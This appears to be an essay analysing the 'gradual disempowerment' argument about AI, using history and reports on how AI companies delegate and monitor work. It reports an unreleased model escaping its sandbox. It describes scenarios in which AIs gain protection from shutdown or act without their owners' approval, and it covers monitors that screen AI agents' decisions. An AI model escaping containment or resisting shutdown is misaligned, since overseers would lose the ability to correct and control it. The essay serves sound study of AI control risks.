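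Kulveit and colleagues also argue that even governments that seized property and committed genocide still relied on people, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge fits this fairly well. It killed well over a million people in less than four years, many of its own cadres fled to Vietnam, and a Vietnamese invasion overthrew it in 1979. But the Soviet Union outlasted the famine of 1932–33 by almost sixty years, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs decades after the famine of 1959–61. The Chinese state's need for peasants did eventually limit that famine. In 1961, after tens of millions had died, Chinese leaders closed the communal kitchens and took less grain from the villages, because starving peasants could not go on feeding the cities.

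### Do states that live on oil ignore their people?

*Rentier states*, which can fund themselves without taxing their people's work, are the closest thing to a natural experiment. The usual example is a government funded by oil revenue. If the participation reply is right, such governments should be less accountable to their people.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He asked whether oil exports as a share of GDP predicted a country's score five years later on a scale from 0 (a perfect autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy). He allowed for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect,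 but exports of food and other crops did not. The participation reply predicts this pattern, because farming employs more people for the same export earnings and sends less money straight to the state.

The evidence on how oil has this effect is thinner. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes tended to be more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the oil effect by only 17 per cent. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect instead of one. He quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

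Oil countries might also be undemocratic for some other reason. When Ross controlled for traits peculiar to the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the oil effect fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. He reports in a footnote that the effect was no longer significant when he compared each country only with itself over time, which statisticians call using fixed effects.

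Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that lasting differences between countries, which earlier studies had failed to measure, could explain both the reliance on oil and the lack of democracy. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and followed countries over time. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Using a fixed-effects model of 163 countries, they again found that oil did not harm democracy, and even a small benefit.

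Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

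They also found a flaw in the country-by-country comparisons, in which an oil state that became slightly more democratic in the 1980s and 1990s can look like evidence against an oil curse. Countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in those years, so oil may still have held that state back.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because the theory is about money that reaches the government, and little oil money did before the 1970s. But they admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, and their estimates depend a good deal on where they divide the data. A large rise in oil income (2,618 dollars per person) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they divide the data at 1980, and by 4.7 points if they divide it at 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy within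 the countries that produce it.

If oil money makes governments less responsive, running short of it should have the opposite effect. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in this period anyway, but relative to the trend among these producers, the gain was still about 9 percentage points after fifteen years. Protests for democracy and competition in elections both increased as government revenue fell. This is good evidence that oil money had helped keep autocrats in power. It is less clear that a new need for taxpayers caused the change, since any government that runs short of money finds it harder to buy loyalty.

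Oil does not always change politics in this way. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that Guyana's enormous recent oil discoveries have not fundamentally transformed its politics. Andersen and Ross note other research finding that oil keeps dictatorships in power but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. This evidence suggests that when a state doesn't depend on taxpayers, people find it harder to win political influence but don't usually lose influence they already have.

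All of these states still needed some people as soldiers, officials and workers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, around nine in ten workers are foreigners. Both economies would stop without them, but they can't vote, and the government can deport them if they cause trouble. Citizens supply far less of the labour and pay little tax, yet they receive generous public services. Citizens also have little say over who governs them, so a state can look after people it hardly needs without giving them control.

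### Why did the rich share the vote?

In the nineteenth century many European governments gave the vote to poorer men, who could be expected to tax the rich. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites did this to prevent revolution. The poor had reason to doubt a mere promise to share wealth, because they were dangerous only now and then, for example in a slump or after a lost war, and the rich could break the promise once the danger had passed. The vote was more believable because it gave the poor power in quiet years too.

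A simplified version of the model makes the logic clearer. Suppose that sharing is worth 1 a year to the poor, and that they value each year at 0.9 of the year before. If they have the vote, they get 1 every year, which is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$$

If they have only a promise, they get 1 now, but in later years they get it only when they could revolt, which happens with probability $q$. The promise is worth

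$$1 + q\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 1 + 9q$$

Suppose a revolution is worth 5 to the poor. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the rich's promise of benefits is worth only 1.9 to them, so the rich have to offer the vote. If revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth 8.2, and the poor will accept it. A frequent threat of revolt can therefore win people benefits but not power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, developed a welfare state before its governments answered to voters.

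Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using data on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which would have alarmed a government whatever it was planning. They didn't use unrest at home, because an argument over reform can itself cause unrest. Countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events nearby. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to reform, but little that economic modernisation did.

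These findings support the participation reply less than they first seem to. The link with war fits the claim that states rewarded people for fighting. But if employers' growing need for skilled workers had won people the vote, modernisation should have mattered more. A revolution does depend on the state needing people, because the state needs soldiers who are willing to shoot at rebels, but the rebels themselves can be unemployed.

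The theory also explains votes for poor men much better than votes for women. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski concluded that governments extended the vote to the poor mainly under threat of revolution, and to women mainly when parties hoped to gain their votes. Swiss women had to win over male voters, who rejected women's suffrage by two to one in a 1959 referendum and accepted it by two to one in 1971. Men's opinions had changed, and it is hard to believe that Switzerland's need for women had changed that much in twelve years.

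### What happens when soldiers refuse?

In February 1986, huge crowds in Manila protected army rebels from troops sent by Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines. The troops would not fire on the crowds, more of the army changed sides, and within days Marcos had fled to Hawaii. He lost power because he depended on soldiers who stopped obeying him.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent achieved their aim within about a year of their peak, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, and those people had friends and relatives in the police and the army. These campaigns were far more likely to succeed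 when members of the security forces changed sides.

Critics have questioned the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots, and found that riots often went with political liberalisation. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin added campaigns that he thought the list had missed and put those with unarmed violence in a separate category. Strictly nonviolent campaigns then no longer had the best record. These disputes matter less for the participation reply than the role of the security forces does. But soldiers often desert a ruler who is already losing, so their defection may be partly a sign that a campaign is succeeding rather than the cause of its success.

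Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Only about 8 per cent of violent ones since 2010 had succeeded. Governments needed workers and soldiers about as much in the 2010s as they had twenty years earlier, so people can lose much of their power to remove a government while it still depends on them.

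Part of Chenoweth's explanation nevertheless supports the participation reply. She thinks recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other kinds of refusal. Average peak participation in campaigns also fell, from about 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. A march shows a government how many people are angry, whereas a general strike also deprives it of something it needs. If movements have neglected strikes, they may still have the power that comes from being needed but not be using it.

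### Scarce workers, free and bound

If being needed gives people influence, becoming scarcer should give them more. The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's people, perhaps more, between 1347 and 1351. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but landlords short of workers broke the law and paid more. Labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next century, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared. Much of western Europe followed a similar course, as the participation reply would predict.

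The opposite happened in Eastern Europe. From the fifteenth century, lords in Prussia, Poland, Bohemia and Russia tied peasants more tightly to the land and demanded more unpaid work from them. A Russian law code of 1649 let lords reclaim runaway serfs however long ago they had fled.

In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that a society can't have free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work all at once. If land is plentiful and peasants are free, they will farm for themselves or demand nearly everything they produce, which leaves landowners with little or no income. Landowners then have a strong reason to take away the peasants' freedom. On this view, people lose their freedom because someone needs their work. Domar knew that western Europe after the plague didn't fit this pattern, and concluded that a scarcity of workers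 could not explain serfdom without also considering what governments did.

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky show how a labor shortage can increase or reduce coercion, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Scarcity raises the value of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing them to work. But it also gives workers better opportunities elsewhere, which makes force less effective.

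Some invented numbers illustrate the landlord's choice. He can pay a free worker a wage $w$, or he can bind a worker, which costs him $s$ for food and shelter and $c$ for guards, courts and catching runaways. Binding is cheaper if

$$s + c < w$$

Suppose that before the plague $w = 3$, $s = 2$ and $c = 2$. A bound worker costs $s + c = 4$, so the landlord hires a free one for 3. The plague then doubles the wage to 6. If the cost of control rises to 5, because nearby towns shelter runaways and rival landlords hire them, a bound worker costs 7 and the workers stay free. If the cost of control rises only to 3, a bound worker costs 5 and the landlord uses force. Scarcity raised the wage equally in both cases, which also gave landlords more reason to avoid paying it.

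The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that peasants in much of western Europe had strong village communities that could resist their lords, while those in the east were less organised. Eastern towns were also generally weaker. But the contrast between east and west is hard to interpret, because eastern serfdom tightened over a century or more after the plague, grain exports to western cities made forced labour more profitable, and historians are unsure how many people the plague killed in parts of the east.

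A comparison within a smaller area, the German-speaking lands of central Europe, gives the participation reply more support. *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021), by Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler, finds that the areas hit hardest by the plague were more likely to develop inclusive political institutions and a more equal distribution of land. So the scarcity of workers seems to have helped people in some places, at least where lords could not easily stop them from taking advantage of it.

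Atlantic slavery is the hardest case for Duvenaud's claim that life can only get so bad when people need you. Caribbean sugar planters depended completely on enslaved workers, but on most sugar islands more enslaved people died than were born. The planters could buy replacements from slave ships, so they did not need to keep any particular worker alive. When the enslaved people of Haiti used their numbers against the planters, they won only after more than twelve years of war.

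### What were the schools for?

Kulveit and colleagues attribute universal public education, among other benefits, to the state's dependence on its citizens. Their evidence includes *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), an article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan that supports only part of their claim.

Paglayan argues that governments built mass school systems to prevent rebellion. After an outbreak of violence, elites worried about the character of the masses and wanted schools to teach children to obey. Primary education in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. After Chile's civil war in 1859, the government expanded schooling, especially in the areas that had rebelled. In an earlier article, *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she found that the arrival of democracy did not on average raise primary enrolment, mostly because non-democratic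 governments had already enrolled many children.

These governments did depend on their people, in that they could not rule a population that kept rebelling. To that extent, Kulveit and colleagues are right to cite Paglayan. But they use the example to show that dependence aligned states with human interests, while she describes states trying to make people serve the state's interests. Schools that teach obedience are meant to make revolt less likely, so they may leave people with less influence than before.

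Schools built to meet the state's need for order could still have helped people in ways their founders never intended. Pupils who learned to read the official catechism could also read a radical newspaper, and literate workers may have found it easier to organise. Paglayan's findings don't show how large any such benefits were.

### Influence without being needed

Being needed was not enough to give people influence. Planters depended on slaves, Russian lords on serfs and Switzerland on its women, but the slaves, serfs and women got little say in return. Those who did gain influence could also withhold what others needed from them. English labourers could move to another village, and Marcos's soldiers could stay in their barracks. Where lords or governments could easily prevent such refusals, their need for people gave them a reason to use force.

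It is harder to tell whether dependence was *necessary*. It must have been for strikes, because a strike by workers nobody needs would not hurt the employer. But people have influenced institutions in other ways. British petitioners helped to end the slave trade, even though its victims had no power to pressure them. Retired people in today's democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet they vote in large numbers, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Swiss women needed a majority of men to agree with them to get the vote, and strikes might have hastened that agreement but did not bring it about.

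So the historical record best supports the weaker claim that being needed helped people, especially those who were free to refuse. This casts doubt on step 5 of the objection, which assumes that replacing loyal staff changes nothing else, but it doesn't show that people lose all influence once nobody needs their work. Pensioners are the most encouraging example, but they won the vote while they or their parents were still working and fighting, and they live among younger people whom the state still needs. History has no example of a whole population in their position.

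## Would obedient AI weaken people's means of correction?

Being needed gave people influence mainly when they could withhold something, such as their work, obedience, taxes or purchases. Even if every AI did exactly what its principal wanted, and so never deceived its owner or seized power, people could still end up with less to withhold.

### Strikes

A strike hurts an employer who can't easily replace the strikers. Once AI can do their jobs, the workers lose that power to the firm's owners. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage in this way, and they expect socially harmful industries to find competent AI workers easily. Today, a firm whose business disgusts many people has fewer applicants to choose from. An obedient AI will work for anyone, so people could no longer hurt the firm by refusing to work there.

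AI breaks a strike mostly because it can do the strikers' work. Obedience weakens the strike further, because an obedient AI will never join it, as human strike-breakers sometimes do.

Workers lose much of this power long before AI has replaced them all. Suppose an organisation can carry out an order as long as a share $m$ of its posts go along with it, and obedient machines fill a share $a$ of the posts. To stop the order, more than $1-m$ of all posts must refuse, and only people refuse. As a share of the human staff, the number who must refuse is therefore more than

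$$\frac{1-m}{1-a}$$

If $m = 0.6$, this gives:

| Posts filled by machines | Human staff who must refuse |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 40% |
| 20% | More than 50% |
| 40% | More than 67% |
| 50% | More than 80% |
| 60% | No refusal is enough |

When machines fill 60 per cent of the posts, the organisation can keep running without any of its people, even though they still fill the other 40 per cent.

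The formula treats all posts as equally important, which they rarely are. A few electricians who keep a data centre running might be able to stop more work than a thousand clerks once could. Automation gives such people more power as long as their employer can't automate their jobs too, and that power gives the employer a strong reason to try.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

In armies and government offices, AI's obedience itself weakens people's ability to correct their government. Human soldiers and police restrain a government because they might join a coup or refuse an order, as Marcos's troops did in Manila. Obedient machines never refuse and have no relatives in the crowd, so if they replace people, everyone outside the chain of command loses this protection against whoever is at the top.

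Governments may find obedient AI officials attractive. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such officials would not build up power bases of their own, take bribes or challenge their superiors out of conviction. Citizens would benefit from an end to bribery, and from reforms that a decent government's officials used to obstruct. But the independence that lets officials obstruct a reform also lets them refuse to help with a massacre. Without it, people's safety would depend much more on who gives the orders.

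Developers could build models that refuse unlawful orders. This would probably help against a coup, where the order is plainly illegal and the plotters have had no time to retrain the models. But a model that refuses its principal is no longer simply obedient, so this proposal concedes the main point. It also protects people only as well as the law does. GideonF warns that law-following AIs could entrench a government that had designed the laws to keep itself in power. Many refusals that people now admire were illegal, such as those of Americans who broke the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 by sheltering people escaping from slavery.

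It may be safer to choose the principal carefully. A principal can be a body instead of a person, so an army's AI could be built to act only on orders that both the president and the legislature had confirmed. Such an AI would be perfectly obedient, yet no single person could use it against the public. The arrangement would still have to work in a crisis in which the president claimed there was no time to ask the legislature.

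### Taxes and redistribution

If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from its profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the state would then care less about its people's skills and productivity. Taxpayers would lose influence to the government, and probably also to the AI companies funding it. Making AI obedient would do little to prevent this, because the loss follows whenever profits replace wages as the main source of tax.

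Kulveit and colleagues may be putting too much weight on taxes. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with their conclusion but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He alludes to the politician Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who pay no federal income tax. They can vote like anyone else. He thinks ordinary people's limited influence rests more on what they could do if pushed, such as striking, rebelling or no longer being there to do the work. Evidence from oil states also suggests that governments that don't need taxpayers are slow to grant people influence, but don't usually take away the influence people already have.

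The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, perhaps as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only shift the burden of keeping the economy responsive to people onto the state. People would then depend on the state just as it was losing its own reasons to look after them.

Automation could reverse the financial dependence between a state and its citizens. Suppose a household earns 50,000 dollars a year and pays 15,000 in tax. If its members stop working, the state loses that 15,000. After automation, they earn nothing, and the state pays them 40,000 a year from its revenue from AI companies. Their refusal to work would no longer cost the state anything, and the state could cut off their entire income.

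In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud adds that a basic income could set people against each other. If the total is fixed, he says, recipients are like baby birds cheeping for the same food, and anyone who gets more by asking leaves less for the others. The government would also have to judge whose way of life deserved support. He grants that people might persuade the government to increase the total, in which case they could all gain.

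Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest. States can tolerate people blocking roads when most people have jobs to go to, but he thinks a state would collapse if 30 or 40 per cent of its people could block roads all day. Wiblin pointed out that this seems to make the same people too weak to influence the state but strong enough to endanger it. Duvenaud answered that their strength would provoke the crackdown, and that a government that no longer needed people to get to work would have less reason to let them move around freely.

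A government could also give in, as European elites did when they extended the vote. This might even be cheap, since generous payments could take up a small share of a much larger economy. But the European elites had to worry that their soldiers would refuse to shoot. A ruler with an obedient army would have less to fear, so losing one means of correction can make another less effective.

### Votes and ownership

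Pensioners depend on the state for much of their income and keep their influence by voting, so redistribution might be safe as long as the vote is secure. But votes only remove someone from office if officials count them, courts uphold the result, and soldiers ignore a president who has lost and won't leave. If obedient AIs do all this work for the president, the election depends on the president's goodwill. AIs working for an independent electoral commission could instead make fraud harder than it is now.

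Even an honest election might not give voters the policies they want. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge and then find that competition stops them from keeping the promise, which will frustrate voters every time. He notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that limits on AI will often sacrifice economic value, and that the more they sacrifice, the more companies gain by getting round them. If only some countries accept limits, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

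Even owning all the AIs might not protect people. Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that if people own them all, the profits will flow back to people and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings, too, started with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He thinks owners who neither produced anything nor understood the economy would be vulnerable, though he admits he has no conclusive story of how they would lose their share.

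The aristocrats are a weak precedent for a world that no human controls, because they lost ground to other people, the owners of factories and mines. Shareholders today own companies they barely understand, and those companies still pay them. But ownership doesn't protect people whose only asset was their ability to work. They lose out to the shareholders, however faithfully the AIs serve those shareholders.

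### Spending

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from *relative* disempowerment, in which they may be rich but have less and less influence over the economy. Suppose households spend 70 of the 100 dollars spent in an economy. The economy then grows tenfold, but household spending only doubles, to 140 dollars out of 1,000. Households can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent. Whoever decides how to spend the other 860 dollars, probably on more AI, now has most of the influence over what firms make.

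People may be able to live well on a small share, since firms will serve a small group of customers who can pay. Duvenaud expects a long and fairly comfortable period, with trouble coming only when growth has made something basic, such as land or energy, scarce. He imagines a family living happily on an acre that could support millions of virtual minds, until society comes to see this as selfish. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that competition from AI could push the price of land, energy and raw materials beyond what people can afford.

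Boycotts would lose force as people lost wages and consumers' share of spending fell. As with taxes, the harm comes from the lost wages, not from AI's obedience. Obedient AI could partly make up for it, because a shopping assistant that checked every purchase would make a boycott much easier to keep to.

### Time and knowledge to review decisions

People can only correct what they know about. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, too large and too complex for humans to oversee closely. They also think that laws which AIs draft and interpret could become too complex for people to deal with directly. Even if an obedient AI answered every question honestly, people could miss things that need correcting because they wouldn't have time to ask about everything.

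Software companies already face a version of this problem. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If a team speeds up a share $p$ of its work by a factor of $s$, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

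Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half reviewing it, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The whole job is then about 1.8 times faster, and even instant writing would only double the speed. A rival that also gives the review to an equally fast AI works ten times faster than before. As a firm's AI improves, careful human review therefore puts the firm further behind such rivals, even if the AI has never disobeyed.

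People at Anthropic could check only a small share of its AI agents' work one item at a time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any moment in August 2026. One automated monitor analysed over a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. That may be a sensible use of people's time, and staff supervise the agents in other ways too, but the reviewers depend on software to choose which transcripts they see.

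Governments could require a human to approve important decisions, but Mowshowitz doubts that this would achieve much. Reviewers who don't understand a decision, and who know that arguing with the AI slows the firm down, would have good reason to approve nearly everything, because they could lose their jobs if they didn't. He also expects many people to agree to act as fronts for AIs.

AI could also act as an advocate for people with little time or money. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. A tenant's AI could read the lease, find the relevant law and draft a complaint within minutes. Since many tenants can't afford a lawyer today, this might give them a stronger means of correction than they have ever had. Mowshowitz expects people to build such tools anyway, and thinks they won't solve the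 central problem. He is probably right about strikes and armies, because an advocate can argue that a strike is justified but can't make the employer need the strikers. Landlords can also buy more advocates than tenants can. The proposal is more promising for review, because people lack the time and knowledge to do it, and an obedient AI can supply some of both.

### Would fewer people hold the power, or nobody?

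When strikes, mutinies and taxes lose their force, owners and rulers gain, because owners no longer have to bargain with workers and rulers no longer have to fear their own troops. In Bales's terms this is domination rather than disenfranchisement, because humans still make the decisions. For no human to end up with power, something must also stop those owners and rulers from redirecting their AIs. But they would be collecting the profits, they could ask their AIs what was happening, and obedient AIs would stop when told to.

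GideonF tries to explain what might stop them by describing eight paths to permanent disempowerment with AIs that shut down when asked. On some of the paths, the principals themselves give up the power to shut AIs down. They might decide that AIs deserve moral consideration, grow attached to them, or fear that hackers or fellow board members would shut them down at the wrong time. Legislators might give AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, and could protect it with an unamendable clause like those in some constitutions. Society might also come to depend on AI so heavily that turning it off would be catastrophic.

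GideonF's paths are idealised scenarios without probabilities, and two of them fit badly with the assumption that AIs are obedient. In one, competition leads someone to build misaligned AIs that take over. In the other, an AI-dominated culture gradually changes people's values, and perhaps the AIs' values too.

The path closest to the composition charge is one where organisations that ever overrule their AIs lose out to those that never do. The principals would find it hard to keep an agreement to use their vetoes together, because each would do best by letting the others use theirs and then taking their business, as in the two-firm game. Mowshowitz thinks this competition will erode even nominal control, because an AI that acts on its own is more efficient than one that waits for its owner. He criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for assuming that an owned AI will stay under its owner's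 control.

Concentration of power requires fewer assumptions than an outcome in which nobody is in control, so it is the more likely danger if AIs are obedient. It also makes that outcome less likely, because two rulers who dislike where competition is taking them can negotiate, but ten thousand firms probably can't. Nobody being in control would require power to stay spread among many competitors, each too weak to slow down the rest.

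### A continuation or a break?

Krueger and Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagree somewhat about how new this is. Krueger sees it as a continuation of older trends and says algorithmic trading and marketing were already turning money into influence. Manheim replied that the trend was at most a couple of decades old unless Krueger meant technology in general, and that even then it had held only recently, in the West and under very narrow conditions. Krueger roughly agreed. Duvenaud expects a break once people are redundant, and told Wiblin that states' need for people was the key thing about to change. He puts the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent by 2100.

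The refusal formula suggests both views could be right. As machines take over more posts, the number of people who have to refuse rises smoothly, which looks like a continuation. But refusal stops working altogether once machines hold 60 per cent of posts, which is a break.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. If Krueger is right, people should already be losing influence, and researchers could measure the loss. If Duvenaud is right, people might notice little until shortly before they became redundant, so doing well now wouldn't be a reason to feel safe. Krueger's view is also closer to the objection, because it treats AI as the latest in a series of similar changes. But AI could still change a lot, since a trend that continues long enough can take away whatever influence people have left.

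### How far has delegation gone?

AI companies have published the most detailed figures, mostly about their own work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic published an index of AI's share of its research and development. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, it led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated or led in over 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

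OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This claim is also based on the company's own measurements.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case about the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The case drew on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's September index uses work records such as Slack messages, so it depends less on people's impressions. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that a METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice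 as fast with AI's help.

Even if every figure is right, doing a share of the work doesn't mean having the same share of the influence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Architects and builders divide their work in roughly the same way, and people still consider architects in control even though they don't lay the bricks.

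Software is also a poor guide to the rest of society. It accounted for nearly half of AI agents' activity through Anthropic's public interface, and other industries had barely started using agents, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The newsletter Latent Space reports from the same study that a human appeared to be involved in about 73 per cent of the agents' actions, and that only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. These figures don't measure whether voters, workers or consumers have less influence than they did five years ago.

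The September index gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic still needs the people who build AI, and so of how much influence that small group has. People at least supervised everything the company measured, so a mass refusal by its researchers in August would have seriously disrupted its work. Such a refusal will become less disruptive if the index keeps rising.

### Letters, resignations and pauses

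AI company staff have been using this influence while they have it. In July 2026 some signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, his departure added to public anxiety about AI. Within about a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both urged a slower pace, though they disagreed about how to achieve it. The timing suggests that staff pressure may have helped, but doesn't prove it.

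Companies have also stopped or delayed some of their work. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This is good evidence that people can still intervene when an AI visibly misbehaves, but weaker evidence about obedient AI, which would not give the same warning.

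Anthropic's delay is a closer test. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that at the end of November Amodei announced the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company wanted better security and alignment first, and denies that any incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

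So a company can hold back for a while and survive, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that competition makes every veto useless. But competition seems to have limited how far Anthropic went. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to investors' demands for fast releases. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised 81.3 billion dollars, so it now answers to many more shareholders.

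Executives made these decisions and can reverse them. The public had no vote on either pause. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, and he wants Congress to require outside testing and let a regulator block the release of models that are too dangerous. Such a law would give the public a means of correction that doesn't depend on the goodwill of a few companies. In September, after Amodei called for regulation and a slower pace, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

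## Could aligned AI give humanity control it never had?

Someone can accept that nobody chose farming or the modern state and still think that humanity could lose the chance to gain control it never had. This reply is about potential, one of the four senses of control.

Garfinkel took roughly this route himself. Having called "losing control of our future" an ambiguous phrase, he suggested three worries to replace it:

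1. Even the most powerful people may have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
2. Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world, because it leaves an unusually large share of their preferences unmet.
3. Humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating strongly and then making some things permanent, and may miss it.

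The first two worries don't depend on anyone ever having chosen the course of history. One can also arise without the other. The people in Garfinkel's *Matrix* example have little control over their own lives, but they may be quite content because most of them don't know this. Obedient AI makes the first worry less likely to come true, at least as Garfinkel put it, because the AIs' owners would still be able to get things done. It helps much less with the second if most people own no AI that matters.

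The third worry is that people will miss out on a better future they could have had. It is the only one of the three that involves something humanity could gain, and it is consistent with the objection's account of history.

### A first and last chance

A commenter on Garfinkel's note proposed the stronger claim that humanity has never had meaningful control, but AI will now take control one way or another, so shaping that transition is "our first and last opportunity". The commenter granted that this is less likely than the weaker claim that AI is *one* such opportunity, but thought it so much more important that it might justify basing most work on AI risk on the bet that it is true.

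*The Choice Transition*, an essay on how humanity might come to steer its future, suggests that the chance to do so might come only once. It defines *deliberate steering* as pursuing large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. Whoever steers this way and becomes dominant could prevent any successor they didn't approve of, so the shift to deliberate steering would probably be permanent. The essay leaves open whether the result would be good and whether humans or AIs would do the steering.

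If AI is obedient, it won't take control "one way or another". Some owner, government or coalition would have to use it to become dominant. If none did, competition would continue and later generations might get another chance, provided they could still act together.

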